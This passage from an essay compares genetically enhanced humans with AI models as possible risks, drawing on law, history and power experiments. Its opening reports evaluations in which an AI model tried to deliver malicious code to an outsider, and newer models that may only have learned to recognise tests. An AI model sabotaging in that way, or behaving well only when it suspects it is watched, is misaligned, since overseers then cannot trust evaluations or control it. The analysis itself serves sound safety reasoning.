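A company that finds a fault in an AI model can train it again. Each unwanted response produces a small correction to all the weights, and the company can repeat this until the behaviour stops. Sometimes researchers can also find the part of a model that represents a particular idea and change it directly. If the result is worse, they can go back to a saved version.

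People change through persuasion, therapy, punishment and experience, all of which leave the outcome partly up to them. Electrical stimulation of the brain's reward circuits could in principle make some behaviour feel better or worse, but it would be much cruder than retraining a model. If the treatment did harm, there would also be no saved version of the brain to restore.

Retraining is less dependable than it sounds, though. In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and another newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. But Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, while the newer models suspected this much more often. So Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made its models safer or only better at recognising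 a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fake. Millidge also acknowledges that training may either remove a fault or teach a system to get past the detector.

An enhanced person on their best behaviour during an assessment would create the same uncertainty, but AI researchers can build a more convincing test and run the same model through it again.

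### Every person is a new case

All copies of a model have the same weights, so what a company learns from one copy applies to the rest. Copies can still behave differently, as they did in the nine bad runs out of 43. But all 43 runs tested the same model, so they suggest that it will misbehave about a fifth of the time on that task. Observing 43 enhanced people once each wouldn't provide such an estimate for any one of them, because each person is different.

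Cloning would not remove the variety. Identical twins are natural clones who usually grow up together, but the German correlations given earlier imply that they still differ about 35% as much as strangers do in authoritarianism and 58% as much in social dominance.

Researchers can average over the differences between individuals if they study enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 SD in some trait, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, they would need about 390 enhanced people and as many others for comparison. To detect a rise in a dangerous trait from 1% to 3% of people, they would need about 760 in each group. They could infer little about any one person from these group results.

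Variety has an advantage, however, because every copy of a model with a hidden fault has the same fault. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* would be happy to hand the future to about ten clones of themselves, each with intelligence and health raised by 2 to 4 standard deviations. The commenter would use different edits for each clone so that no single editing mistake could affect them all in the same way. The clones would still inherit the commenter's weaknesses, and studying one clone would not be enough to be sure about the others.

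### Twenty years for each result

The investigation of Mythos 5 took about three months, while assessing each group of enhanced children would take about 20 years. If the first group were born tomorrow, and each later group were born only after the previous one had been assessed, only three groups would reach adulthood before 2100.

Parents and teachers would notice cruelty or habitual lying within a few years, but other traits would take more than 20 years to show, because few 20-year-olds have much power. Millidge points out that wealth and power tend to corrupt people over time, so the most important evidence about an enhanced person might arrive when they are 50.

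A programme that didn't wait for its first children to grow up would expand before anyone knew how they had turned out. At 1,000 births a year, 20,000 children would be born before the oldest turned 20. Millidge imagines a far larger programme that spends about a trillion dollars a year, comparable to spending on AI data centres. At a very rough $100,000 per child, it would produce 10 million people a year, or 200 million before the first reached 20. They would be citizens with the same rights as anyone else, so no one could withdraw them the way a company can withdraw a faulty AI model from all its users.

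The delay has some benefits. Millidge grants that the birth of the first group would give everyone 10 to 20 years' warning. kh, replying to Millidge, counts the cost of experimenting on people, and the possibility that it may be immoral or illegal, among the advantages of enhancement, because these obstacles limit how fast human abilities can grow. They also limit how fast anyone can learn whether enhanced people are safe, so the delay protects society only if the programme stays small until that evidence is available.

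### What long experience of people can replace

People have managed without inspecting one another's brains. kh argues that humanity has long experience of raising children, and that voters, politicians and researchers would start with much better intuitions about millions of human Einsteins than about a new kind of AI. They already know, for example, that most people think killing and stealing are very wrong and would not kill in normal circumstances. No one had comparable knowledge of Mythos 5, which was released the month before the incident.

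This experience doesn't make people good at detecting lies. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people told lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People judge character better from a long record. Employers ask for references and promote people in steps, and parents watch a child for years, beginning before the child can lie convincingly. An enhanced child would probably learn to deceive earlier than most, so parents might have less time to observe the child before then.

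A long record also helps only if the observers understand what they see. A teacher who has known hundreds of teenagers can recognise a charming, unscrupulous one from having met others like that. No teacher has met anyone 7 SD above average in intelligence, and such a person's actions might make sense only to someone nearly as able. Other enhanced people could do some of the judging. The commenter who proposed the clones would accept 1% of enhanced people being psychopaths, because the others could deal with them, but thought 10% rather high.

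If a child gains 7 IQ points, ordinary experience with people can almost entirely replace inspection, because society already contains millions of people like that. If a child gains 50 points, that experience still helps early on, while adults can follow what the child is doing and why, but it becomes less reliable as the child overtakes them.

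## What can restrain an enhanced person

Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of a group of enhanced people turned out to be highly capable sociopaths who were plotting to take over. A company can switch off a dangerous AI model, but the options Millidge considers for these people are to execute them, imprison them for life or somehow brainwash them. Millidge concludes that "we rapidly spiral towards dystopia."

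Stopping an enhanced person who is plotting with others to seize power by force is easier than it sounds, because such a conspiracy is already a crime. In many countries, police can arrest people who have agreed to commit a serious crime before they carry it out, and Britain can also prosecute someone who prepares a terrorist attack alone. It is harder to restrain an enhanced person who alarms everyone who knows them but has broken no law. Nobody can read that person's intentions, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to act on a prediction about what they would do.

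### What the law allows before an offence

Parents lose their legal authority when a child becomes an adult, at 18 in most countries. Governments can do little even before then. The European Court of Human Rights allows them to place an at-risk child who is not suspected of an offence in a closed institution for education and protection. This must be a last resort and for the child's own benefit. They may not do so just to correct the child's behaviour or prevent further offences.

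A sponsor who paid for someone's genome and schooling has no claim on their career once they turn 18. The US Constitution bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, the European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labour, and courts will not normally make people keep working under a contract they want to leave. Military conscription is the main exception. A government might conscript an enhanced person to work in a laboratory, but it would struggle to make them think hard.

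Courts can confine some people for what they might do, but only under narrow conditions. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court allowed Kansas to keep Leroy Hendricks, who had a long history of sexually abusing children, in custody after his prison sentence. Hendricks testified that he could not control his desires when he got "stressed out". The court allowed the detention because Kansas had to prove both that he was dangerous and that he had a mental abnormality or personality disorder that put the danger beyond his control. The state also had to release him once the danger ended. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the court repeated that states may do this only in "certain narrow circumstances" and added that they must prove the person has serious difficulty controlling their behaviour, which a sociopath patient enough to hide a plan for twenty years does not have.

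An earlier case, *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), comes closer to Millidge's. Terry Foucha had entered a couple's home with a revolver and fired at police. A judge found him not guilty by reason of insanity, and Louisiana sent him to a psychiatric hospital. He recovered, but doctors reported that he had an antisocial personality, which they considered untreatable and not a mental illness, and one doctor would not certify that he was harmless. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Louisiana could not hold him indefinitely on that basis. It warned that the state's reasoning would also justify holding convicts with similar personalities after their sentences ended. Justice O'Connor, who voted with the majority, thought a narrower law might be acceptable, but only for people a court had already found to have committed a crime.

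The European Court of Human Rights similarly does not allow preventive detention as a general policy against a person, or a category of people, whom the authorities consider dangerous. The authorities must be preventing a specific offence, with a known place, time and victim, and must release the person as soon as the risk has passed.

The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to allow preventive detention when the person has a mental disorder. In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), it let Germany detain a man who had served ten years for a sexually motivated murder. Psychiatrists had diagnosed severe sexual sadism, German judges had found a high risk that he would commit another such crime, and he had access to therapy and regular reviews. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the court ruled against Germany. That prisoner had a "strong propensity" to violence but, according to an expert, no disorder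 that still needed medical treatment. Germany had abolished its ten-year limit on such detention after his conviction and then held him beyond ten years, which the court considered a retrospective penalty.

A frightened government could therefore try to widen the definition of mental disorder. In 1999 Britain proposed detaining people with a "dangerous severe personality disorder" even if they had committed no crime. The researchers Alec Buchanan and Morven Leese estimated in 2001 that doctors would have to detain six such people for a year to prevent one from acting violently. Their estimate came from studies of unenhanced people, many with a record of violence. Predictions about enhanced people with no such record would probably be less accurate.

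### Why genetic origin cannot justify fewer rights

A government might instead restrict all enhanced people, for example by barring them from public office or AI laboratories, but existing law favors equal treatment. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives equal rights to all human beings, and the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine forbids discrimination against people because of their genetic heritage.

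Parliaments can change laws, but the moral reasons for equal treatment would remain. Enhanced people did not choose their genomes. Two people could have the same polygenic score, one through selection and the other by chance. It would be odd to give them different rights. People also do not normally lose their freedom for belonging to a riskier group. Men commit about nine in ten homicides, but almost nobody thinks the state should confine all men. If a tenth of enhanced people were dangerous, a rule against all of them would restrict nine harmless people for each dangerous one.

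Such a rule could also create the danger it is meant to prevent, by giving people who had little else in common a shared grievance. It would be fairer to regulate dangerous activities, whoever carries them out. Laboratories that handle lethal viruses already vet their staff, and a similar rule for the most powerful AI systems would cover enhanced and unenhanced people alike.

### What restrains capable people now

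Very intelligent people do not automatically gain power. One commenter in an online discussion of enhancement suspected that voters had often preferred the less intelligent candidate. Those who gain power usually need other people to carry out their plans. A general needs soldiers and a company founder needs engineers, and any of them can refuse an order or go to the police. Someone who cheats colleagues at 25 may find that nobody will work with them ten years later.

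The law works partly because police and courts do not have to outthink an offender at every moment. A person 7 standard deviations above average in intelligence still has only one body and can be arrested, so they would have to avoid mistakes for a whole lifetime to escape the law. Constitutions also divide power among people who want to keep their share of it. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition."

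kh expects these restraints to keep protecting ordinary people, because enhanced people would use the same institutions. A law that stops swindlers from cheating the parents of a young genius out of their house would also protect an Amish farmer. Everyone would breathe the same air, and most people would be connected through a fairly short chain of friends and relatives who cared about one another.

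A gap of 50 IQ points would weaken some of these restraints more than others. Reputation and regulation depend on someone understanding what a person has done. A bank can break the rules undetected if its regulator cannot follow its accounts, and an enhanced person's research might be equally hard to follow. The need for soldiers or engineers is a more robust restraint, because they can refuse to help without understanding the whole plan. But that restraint weakens if AI systems can do their work.

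### Power without accountability

One critic of enhancement argues that ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence of what people would do with great power. An AI system's good behaviour is little reassurance while its developers can shut it down. People without power may likewise be nice because they have to be. Most of the people around us have never had much power without having to answer for it, but enhancement might give some people that kind of power.

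Observing real leaders can't settle the matter, because selfish people may be more likely to seek power. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning power at random. In their first experiment, 162 business students at a Swiss university became leaders and divided points, which were worth money, between themselves and either one or three followers in the same room. Nobody knew who led whom. A leader could keep the standard division, share more equally, or take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which cost the followers 180. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose one of the two selfish options.

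| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, researchers first asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Leaders then made decisions over 15 rounds. A randomly chosen group received two more followers after the fifth round and access to the very selfish option after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness in the poll, 47% of those with little power never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who had gained power. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them against the effect of power.

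The comparison does not separate the effect of power from that of temptation, because the fourth option tripled the possible gain. Extra followers also spread the harm, so each of three lost 20 points where a single follower would have lost 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have eased leaders' consciences. The participants were students, who made one kind of decision with no risk of getting caught.

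Of the leaders with little power, 53% also broke the rule they had endorsed, which may be the most worrying result for an enhanced person. Anonymity seems to have been enough for them to break it. Accountability, which institutions can provide, therefore looks at least as important as limits on power. The researchers also measured intelligence, but they don't list it among the traits that predicted a slide into selfishness. Openness, which enhanced people would probably have more of, was associated with a smaller slide, but the researchers were reluctant to interpret that result.

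People also differ in how they respond to power. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, selfish choices increased most among powerful leaders with high testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers told 206 people that they had earned the best leadership score but made only half of them boss. Power increased the sense of entitlement among those with high testosterone, and with it their willingness to misuse their position. But Mead (2018) notes in the paper on that experiment that not everyone misuses power. Sponsors could therefore learn something about how an enhanced person responds to power by giving them responsibility in small steps and checking the results, if the person did not know which decisions the sponsors would check.

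### Shared values and restraint by equals

In response to the worry about power, Benson-Tilsen argues that enhanced people would still be human. They would feel love, fear, empathy and guilt, depend on adults throughout childhood, and learn most of what they know from others. Benson-Tilsen thinks this gives people a "radical openness to co-creating shared values", meaning they can change their aims as they live and talk with others. Benson-Tilsen does not consider this a guarantee, but guesses that about 99% of people are kind or at least harmless, even when they could choose to do harm.

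Critics in the same discussion thought that figure was too high. One put it at 90% at most, citing the number of psychopaths and narcissists and the wars and genocides of the twentieth century. The Swiss experiments also suggest that many more than 1% of people will harm others a little when nobody can hold them responsible, though taking a few dollars from a stranger is much less serious than seizing a country.

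Benson-Tilsen and the critic argued about whether openness would work on the worst people. Benson-Tilsen thought even Hitler might have given up his murderous aims after a few years of regular conversation with an exceptionally skilled listener. The critic answered that values are much harder to change in adulthood, and that Hitler would have had to lose control of Germany first. The second objection matters more, because a dictator can dismiss the listener. Openness therefore restrains people best before they become powerful, while they still need to get on with others.

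The commenter on kh's post who would accept 1% of enhanced people being psychopaths relies instead on the others outnumbering them, and adds that the psychopaths would have a reason to cooperate because a dangerous AI would threaten them too. Among 1,000 enhanced people, 1% would mean 10 psychopaths and 990 others. If a tenth were psychopaths, as Millidge imagines, there would be 100 psychopaths and 900 others.

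No enhanced person is likely to be far ahead of the others, either. With the spread of ability estimated earlier for repeated selection, the most intelligent of the 1,000 would typically be about 4 IQ points ahead of the second. In a group of ten, the expected lead is about 8 points, still small compared with the group's advantage over unenhanced people. The oldest could have a larger advantage for a while, because a 30-year-old has had time to acquire money and allies while the next group is still at school.

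Peers must also notice the danger and be willing to act. Ordinary people regularly overlook a friend's misconduct or profit from it. The critic of Benson-Tilsen asked what would happen if a group of enhanced children found and befriended one another. Friends might report a member who planned a murder but be slower to object if the group began taking privileges they all enjoyed. Equals can restrain one another without protecting anyone outside the group, as the history of the Mamluks shows.

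### Servants who became rulers

The Mamluks were slave soldiers. Dealers bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and sold them to rulers in Egypt and Syria. The boys converted to Islam, trained for years in riding and archery, and usually gained their freedom when they finished. With no family nearby, they depended on their master and on the comrades they grew up with. Rulers hoped this would make them more loyal than local soldiers, who had relatives and land to protect.

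Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, distrusted his other troops and bought Mamluks in unusually large numbers. He quartered a favoured regiment on an island in the Nile. In 1249 a French crusade invaded, and the sultan died during the war. The Mamluks did much to defeat the crusaders early in 1250. The sultan's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began giving important posts to his own followers. In May, a group of his father's Mamluks killed him. Within months one of them, Aybak, was sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

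The Ottomans had slave soldiers of their own, the Janissaries. From the late fourteenth century, officials took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them and trained them as infantry. The most able went to palace schools, and some became chief minister. The Janissaries helped force one sultan off the throne in 1512 and killed another, Osman II, in 1622, after rumours that he planned to replace them. But they never put one of their own on the throne.

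| | Mamluks in 1250 | Janissaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rival forces | No other troops in Egypt could stop them | Provincial cavalry with its own lands and commanders |
| Loyalty | To a dead master and to one another | To their corps and to the ruling family |
| Ruling family | Its heir was a newcomer, with rival relatives in Syria | Almost nobody accepted a sultan from any other family |
| Threat to their position | The new sultan was replacing them | Several sultans tried to replace them |
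| Result | They took the throne and kept it for 267 years | They removed sultans but served the same dynasty until 1826 |

Both groups turned on rulers who threatened to replace them, so the threat alone does not explain why only the Mamluks took over. The larger differences were that the Mamluks faced no comparable force and had been loyal to a man who was now dead. The Janissaries' position became more secure as they gained the right to marry, trade and enrol their sons. These rights also gave them more to defend against reform. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, but only after building up loyal artillery and winning over the clergy and much of the public.

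The Mamluks had nearly fifty sultans, who lasted less than six years each on average, and many lost the throne to a coup or a murder. Rival Mamluks therefore restrained individual sultans quite effectively, but power passed from one Mamluk to another and never returned to the Egyptians. This seriously weakens the hope that enhanced people will keep one another in check. Their rivalry would protect ordinary people only if those people kept some power of their own, such as votes, courts and control of the army.

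The comparison is also imperfect because the Mamluks were trained soldiers who lived together and held the weapons, while enhanced people would be free citizens in many occupations. Under Benson-Tilsen's plan, enhanced people would grow up in different families and places, which would remove much of the solidarity that barracks produced. Historians also pay more attention to slave soldiers who rebelled than to those who served quietly. But the takeover in Egypt was not unique, since former slave soldiers also founded a sultanate in Delhi in the thirteenth century.

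The lesson that carries over best is the danger of relying on one group for something vital. Al-Salih's successor needed the Mamluks but could not control them. If a few enhanced people became the only ones able to judge whether an advanced AI was safe, they could set their own terms even without weapons. The Ottoman example suggests setting up a second group in advance, with different backers, that can do the same work.

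### A scientist who changed his mind

Andrei Sakharov is a closer match for the researchers an AI safety programme hopes to produce. He joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948, at 27, and became one of its most important designers. The state had almost total control over his surroundings. He lived for years in a closed city that did not appear on maps, among colleagues who had passed security checks, and received high pay and the country's top honours. He also believed in the work, because he thought peace required both superpowers to have the bomb.

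Sakharov's doubts came from the same expertise. In 1958 he calculated that fallout would eventually kill about 10,000 people for every megaton exploded in the atmosphere. In 1961 he urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume testing, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of other officials. He kept working on weapons for several more years. His 1968 essay called for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West, and after it appeared abroad the authorities removed him from secret work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In 1980 the government exiled him to the city of Gorky and kept him there under police watch until 1986.

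The Soviet state could take away Sakharov's job and isolate him, but it could not restore his loyalty or make him useful again. It learned of his change of mind only gradually, some ten to twenty years after he joined the project. A sponsor who relied on an enhanced scientist might learn of such a change just as late, and by then the scientist would have finished the most important work.

But Sakharov was unusual. Yulii Khariton, who directed Sakharov's laboratory, stayed in charge for more than four decades, and most of their colleagues never protested in public. Sakharov also dissented openly, which gave the government a chance to respond. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American and British bomb projects, secretly passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945, and nobody caught him until 1950.

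Many people now think Sakharov was right in his dispute with the Soviet state. A system strict enough to keep him loyal would have silenced his warnings about fallout. AI laboratories can guard against someone like Fuchs by requiring two people to approve any dangerous step, which still leaves both free to object in public.

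## Harms short of catastrophe

The Soviet state prized Sakharov while he was useful and exiled him when he objected. Enhanced children could also be prized for their usefulness and punished for objecting, even if they never threaten anyone. Enhancement could also harm people who never used it.

### Pressure on the child

Parents who have paid for intelligence may make their child feel loved for being clever. Benson-Tilsen's *Downside risks of genomic selection* warns that families who value children for the selected traits could give them too little love and security. Selection will also disappoint many parents. By Nucleus's figures, about 23 in 100 children chosen as the best of ten embryos would be less intelligent than the child the couple could have expected without choosing. Benson-Tilsen describes how a parent with too much faith in genes might give the child no guidance and then blame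 the child for wasted potential.

Habermas's worry about designed children applies even if the chosen genes have very little effect. According to *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, he was mainly concerned with how it would affect children to know that someone had chosen their genes.

Benson-Tilsen uses "conscription" for attempts to force a capable child into someone else's project, such as a government's war, a movement's mission or a career the parents have picked. People who do this may lie to the child, isolate them and punish any sign of independence. Benson-Tilsen thinks adults are more likely to apply milder pressure, by pigeonholing the child and pushing them to take on tasks. But even mild pressure might strongly affect a child raised to make AI safe. Someone who believes at 12 that billions of lives depend on their work will find it hard to choose music instead, even if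 their parents would allow it.

High ability alone doesn't seem to make children unhappy, since gifted adolescents are on average slightly less neurotic than others. But most gifted adolescents can find friends near their own level, which would be harder for a child 50 points above average parents. That child would have an IQ of about 150, and only about one in 16 school years of 150 pupils would include another child like that. Other people might be hostile out of envy or a dislike of intellectuals. Where the method was illegal, the family might also hide the child's origin from doctors and from other enhanced children who could have become friends. Benson-Tilsen adds that children who grow up traumatised might later harm others out of fear, but expects parents who go to this much trouble to be more caring than most, although nobody has studied such families.

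### The right to an open future

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a limit on how far parents may shape a child's life. Adults have rights that small children cannot yet use, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg argued that other people must protect these rights until the child grows up. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street yet, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate the child's right to do so later. Feinberg called these rights together the child's right to an open future.

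Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, shows that this right could mean very different things. A strong version requires parents to keep open every option that the future adult might permissibly choose. A moderate version requires only a reasonable range of skills and options, and a weak one protects only the child's developing capacity to make decisions.

Suppose a couple select an embryo for very high intelligence, hoping the child will help make AI safe. The genetic choice looks acceptable. Battisti (2020), in *Genetic Enhancement and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that better general intelligence may widen the range of lives open to a child. In Battisti's view, choosing a child's personality violates the right to an open future, and choosing one specific type of intelligence may too. Battisti also discusses critics who reject all enhancement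 because parents can't know which abilities the child will want. Their objection is weak against general intelligence, which helps with almost any plan, but strong against a genome chosen to produce an obsessive programmer.

The upbringing is harder to defend. Ten years of intensive mathematics leave little time for the violin, which is very hard to master later. The strong reading would forbid such a childhood, along with the Polgárs' chess lessons and nearly every other serious commitment, because no child can train for everything. The moderate reading would allow it if the child also had a broad education and could realistically choose another career at 18. But a child could have all that and still feel unable to leave if a sponsor had said that humanity might die without them. The sponsor would not have removed any skill or option, so even a generous version of Feinberg's right could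 fail to protect against the worst harm.

Millum doubts that Feinberg proved children have a right to an open future. Cutting off a baby's legs is wrong even without such a right, because it injures the baby now. It also destroys a capacity, whereas most disputes about upbringing concern particular options. Respecting autonomy means respecting people's decisions when they make them, so a duty to respect the decisions a child will make as an adult does not by itself limit what parents may decide for the child today. Millum finds the moderate reading of the right more plausible, but that reading gives no method for deciding which options matter. *No right to an open future* concludes that talk of the right only obscures the considerations that matter, such as the child's interests. For the AI child, that would mean asking whether the pressure harms them, which is a better question than how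 many careers remain open.

In *A Child's Right to a Decent Future?* (2012), the philosopher Robert Sparrow would replace a child's right to an open future with a right to a decent one, meaning a reasonable range of chances to live a flourishing life. Sparrow admits that people in a multicultural society will disagree about what flourishing is, and points out that "the best child" can mean best for the parents, for society or for the child. Parents who had to choose what was best for society might have to pick a child who would be content in a low-status job. A plan to breed AI researchers also puts society first. Benson-Tilsen's "motivational firewall" would let parents put the child first, if they respected it.

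### Children who go out of date

A child created for a task may grow up to find that AI has already done it, or that younger and better-enhanced children can do it better.

Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, argues that everyone whose genes parents had improved would become obsolete. Gene editing for enhancement is far beyond present abilities, so people who think the debate is urgent must expect rapid progress. If progress is that fast, children conceived in 2040 will have better enhancements than those conceived in 2035. Effective genetic enhancement has to happen in the embryo, so nobody can update it later in the way that a worker with outdated skills can retrain.

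Sparrow expects several harms if genetic enhancement keeps improving. Parents who wanted the best genes would see their child fall behind by their own standard, and the child would probably notice their disappointment. Employers would compete for young people for a few years and then prefer the next group. Ageing would become more distressing because people would meet a growing number of others with better genes, and some evidence suggests that people dislike being outranked more than they enjoy outranking others. People without any enhancement would also be outdated. Sparrow worries most that human beings would come to see themselves as products, because only things that people make or use become obsolete. Sparrow calls the psychological and social predictions speculative and admits that it is somewhat quixotic to oppose a technology because it might get better.

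A published reply, *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, argues that progress will be too slow for people to be ranked by year of birth. Early edits would have small effects on intelligence, and nobody could tell whether a new method was better until the children had grown up. Trade-offs would also make a single ranking doubtful. The edit He Jiankui attempted, for example, was meant to protect against HIV but may increase vulnerability to West Nile virus.

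Embryo selection has so far improved gradually, as this reply predicts. Nucleus's better score adds only about 1.4 IQ points to the expected gain from selecting among ten embryos, a difference nobody would notice in a child. But repeated selection in the laboratory would raise the gain from about 7 points to about 50 in one step, and the last children born before that step would be far behind the first born after it. People may also feel outdated before any evidence exists, because companies already advertise calculated gains and parents who believe the advertisements won't wait 20 years for evidence before making comparisons.

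Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, argues that even rapid progress in gene editing would be no reason to withhold it. He imagines that editing could extend his life from 80 years to 160, and that ten years later it could give other people 320. He says he would be furious if regulators denied him the extra 80 years to spare him the comparison with people who live longer. In his view, people can avoid envy and regret, and societies can choose to treat everyone as equals.

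Savulescu adds that parents who waited ten years would normally have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The earlier child therefore can't complain that waiting would have given them a better life. The exception is an embryo that the parents could have kept frozen until editing improved, so he suggests banning long storage. The argument applies to complaints about the timing of conception, but not to complaints about how parents or employers treat the child afterwards.

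Savulescu is most convincing about health and long life, which are worth having whatever other people have, and less so about work, where an employee can overcome envy and still lose a job to someone more able. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) calls this competition between successive groups an "enhanced rat race".

### What money can fix

Wealthy families are buying embryo screening first. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that Orchid Health charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, on top of about $15,000 for a cycle of IVF. Nucleus sells screening and IVF together for about $40,000. The Hastings Center's *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Genetically Enhance our Children* describes the fear of a "genobility", in which money and genes reinforce each other. Bans do not necessarily prevent this. *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*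 (Darnovsky and Hosman, 2017) counted more than 40 countries that prohibited changing the human germline, but people who could afford to travel would still have access if other countries allowed it.

Defenders of enhancement reply that gradual uptake would give governments time to respond, that enhanced and unenhanced people would overlap in ability, and that the price could fall. But the overlap would be wide only if the gain were small. An unenhanced child picked at random would outscore an enhanced one 37% of the time after a gain of 7 points, but only about 1% after a gain of 50.

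A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* guesses that a strongly selected embryo, made by a method that doesn't exist yet, could cost $5,000 to $25,000. IVF would add another $8,000 to $20,000, much of which the commenter blames on regulation and drug pricing. The total would be $13,000 to $45,000, roughly what American public schools spend on one pupil in one to three years. At that price, a rich country could pay for every family that wanted it, but Benson-Tilsen's estimate in 2024 was about $100,000. The commenter favours vouchers that parents could use for any genetic choice, so that officials would not decide which traits to promote.

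### What money cannot fix

Subsidies would not end the competition for things that only a few people can have. Everyone can benefit from a new cure, including people less intelligent than its inventor, but a university with 1,000 places can't admit 2,000 students. The table shows an unenhanced child's chance of entering a hypothetical elite profession that takes the 1% of young people with the highest IQs, assuming that IQ follows a bell curve with the usual spread among both enhanced and unenhanced children.

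| Share of children who are enhanced | Enhancement adds 7 points | Enhancement adds 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 102 | 1 in 350 |
| 10% | 1 in 120 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 230 | 1 in 28 million |

Cheaper enhancement therefore makes things worse for everyone who stays unenhanced. Some parents would refuse it on religious or moral grounds even if it were free, and people already born could not have it at all. The table exaggerates the effect, because employers also care about character, experience and contacts. Still, if enhancement added 50 points, unenhanced people would lose nearly all such places once a tenth of children were enhanced.

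Parents who dislike enhancement might then feel they had no choice. Battisti uses Buchanan's idea of a "dominant cooperative framework", roughly the way a society organises its work and institutions, which determines the abilities people need. Office work, for example, requires reading, which medieval farming did not. Battisti concludes that parents have no duty to enhance children today, because unenhanced children still have a reasonable range of opportunities, but that such a duty might arise if the framework changed. Many separate decisions to enhance could change the framework without a public vote.

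Institutions built for the present range of ability might also work badly. Most schools group children by age, and contract law largely assumes that adults can look after their own interests when they sign. Neither arrangement suits a society in which some 12-year-olds can outwit most adults. Benson-Tilsen worries that society might invest less in unenhanced children and neglect moral education because intelligence had become easier to produce. If enhancement added 7 IQ points, a school that gave enhanced pupils extra teaching would often pick the less able child. The school would make fewer such mistakes if the gain were 50 points, but it would also be more tempted to favour enhanced pupils.

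kh is more hopeful about jobs. Enhanced people would be slow and expensive to raise, so kh expects someone with an IQ of 100 to remain employable for a long time, whereas a company could copy a superhuman AI cheaply. This is plausible for most work, because even a large enhancement programme would fill only a small share of jobs for decades. It offers less comfort to people competing for the few most desirable positions.

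### Whether enhanced people would matter more

Some philosophers think a large enough gain in ability could also change a person's moral status, which is the moral weight a being has in its own right. Most people, for example, would save a cat from a fire before a rock, and a person before a cat.

Buchanan argued in 2009 that moral status stops rising at personhood, which he defined as the capacity to reason about what to do and to hold oneself and others accountable. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar, 2012) quotes him as writing that "what matters is whether one has the capacity in question". Some people reason much better than others, yet they all have equal status. Buchanan thought enhanced people would also have the same status as everyone else.

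Agar replies that the equality of existing people shows only that differences within the human range don't affect moral status. A language school may put students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class above it. Agar counts three known levels of status: things such as rocks, animals that can feel, and persons. Since reasoning can improve without limit, Agar thinks there is probably a fourth. We can't describe it because understanding it would take the ability that defines it. We would have to trust those who had that ability, just as Agar trusts mathematicians who say that 0.999… equals 1.

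Even if these superior beings treated everyone exactly as morality requires, as Agar assumes, ordinary people would suffer. It may be permissible to sacrifice a few people to prevent a disaster, for example by sending workers to their deaths to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. We go further with animals and experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, even though monkeys seldom receive those treatments. Beings of higher status might be entitled to use ordinary people in the same way. Nobody has a duty to create such beings, so Agar concludes that taking this risk would be wrong.

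Three levels are a small basis for predicting a fourth. Each step up also added a new capacity, first feeling and then reasoning, whereas higher intelligence may only improve a capacity that people already have. Agar's conclusion also requires that people are safe from being used for others' benefit because nobody ranks above them. If they are safe because they can reason, superior beings would not change that. Agar points to our treatment of animals, but animals lack the kind of reasoning that Buchanan thinks protects people.

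Buchanan's argument also rests on an unproved premise. He finds the idea of a higher moral status unconvincing because nobody has described what would qualify a being for it. But he concedes that this could be a failure of imagination, and humans would find it hard to describe a threshold that none of them has reached.

A commentary on Agar's paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* questions whether enhanced people would reach his conclusion in good faith, and whether we should believe them if they did. The critic doubts that experts can settle moral questions as they can mathematical ones. People have slowly come to agree about slavery and women's rights, but those changes gave more people equal status rather than creating a higher one. Enhanced people would also benefit from concluding that they were entitled to use others, which is a reason to distrust them. But nobody can test either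 Agar's or the critic's predictions about what enhanced people would sincerely believe.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that beings of higher moral status are possible but denies that creating them must be wrong. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, adds that ordinary people could lose some protection without the overall distribution becoming worse. That might satisfy an impartial observer, but the people who lost protection would have little reason to accept it.

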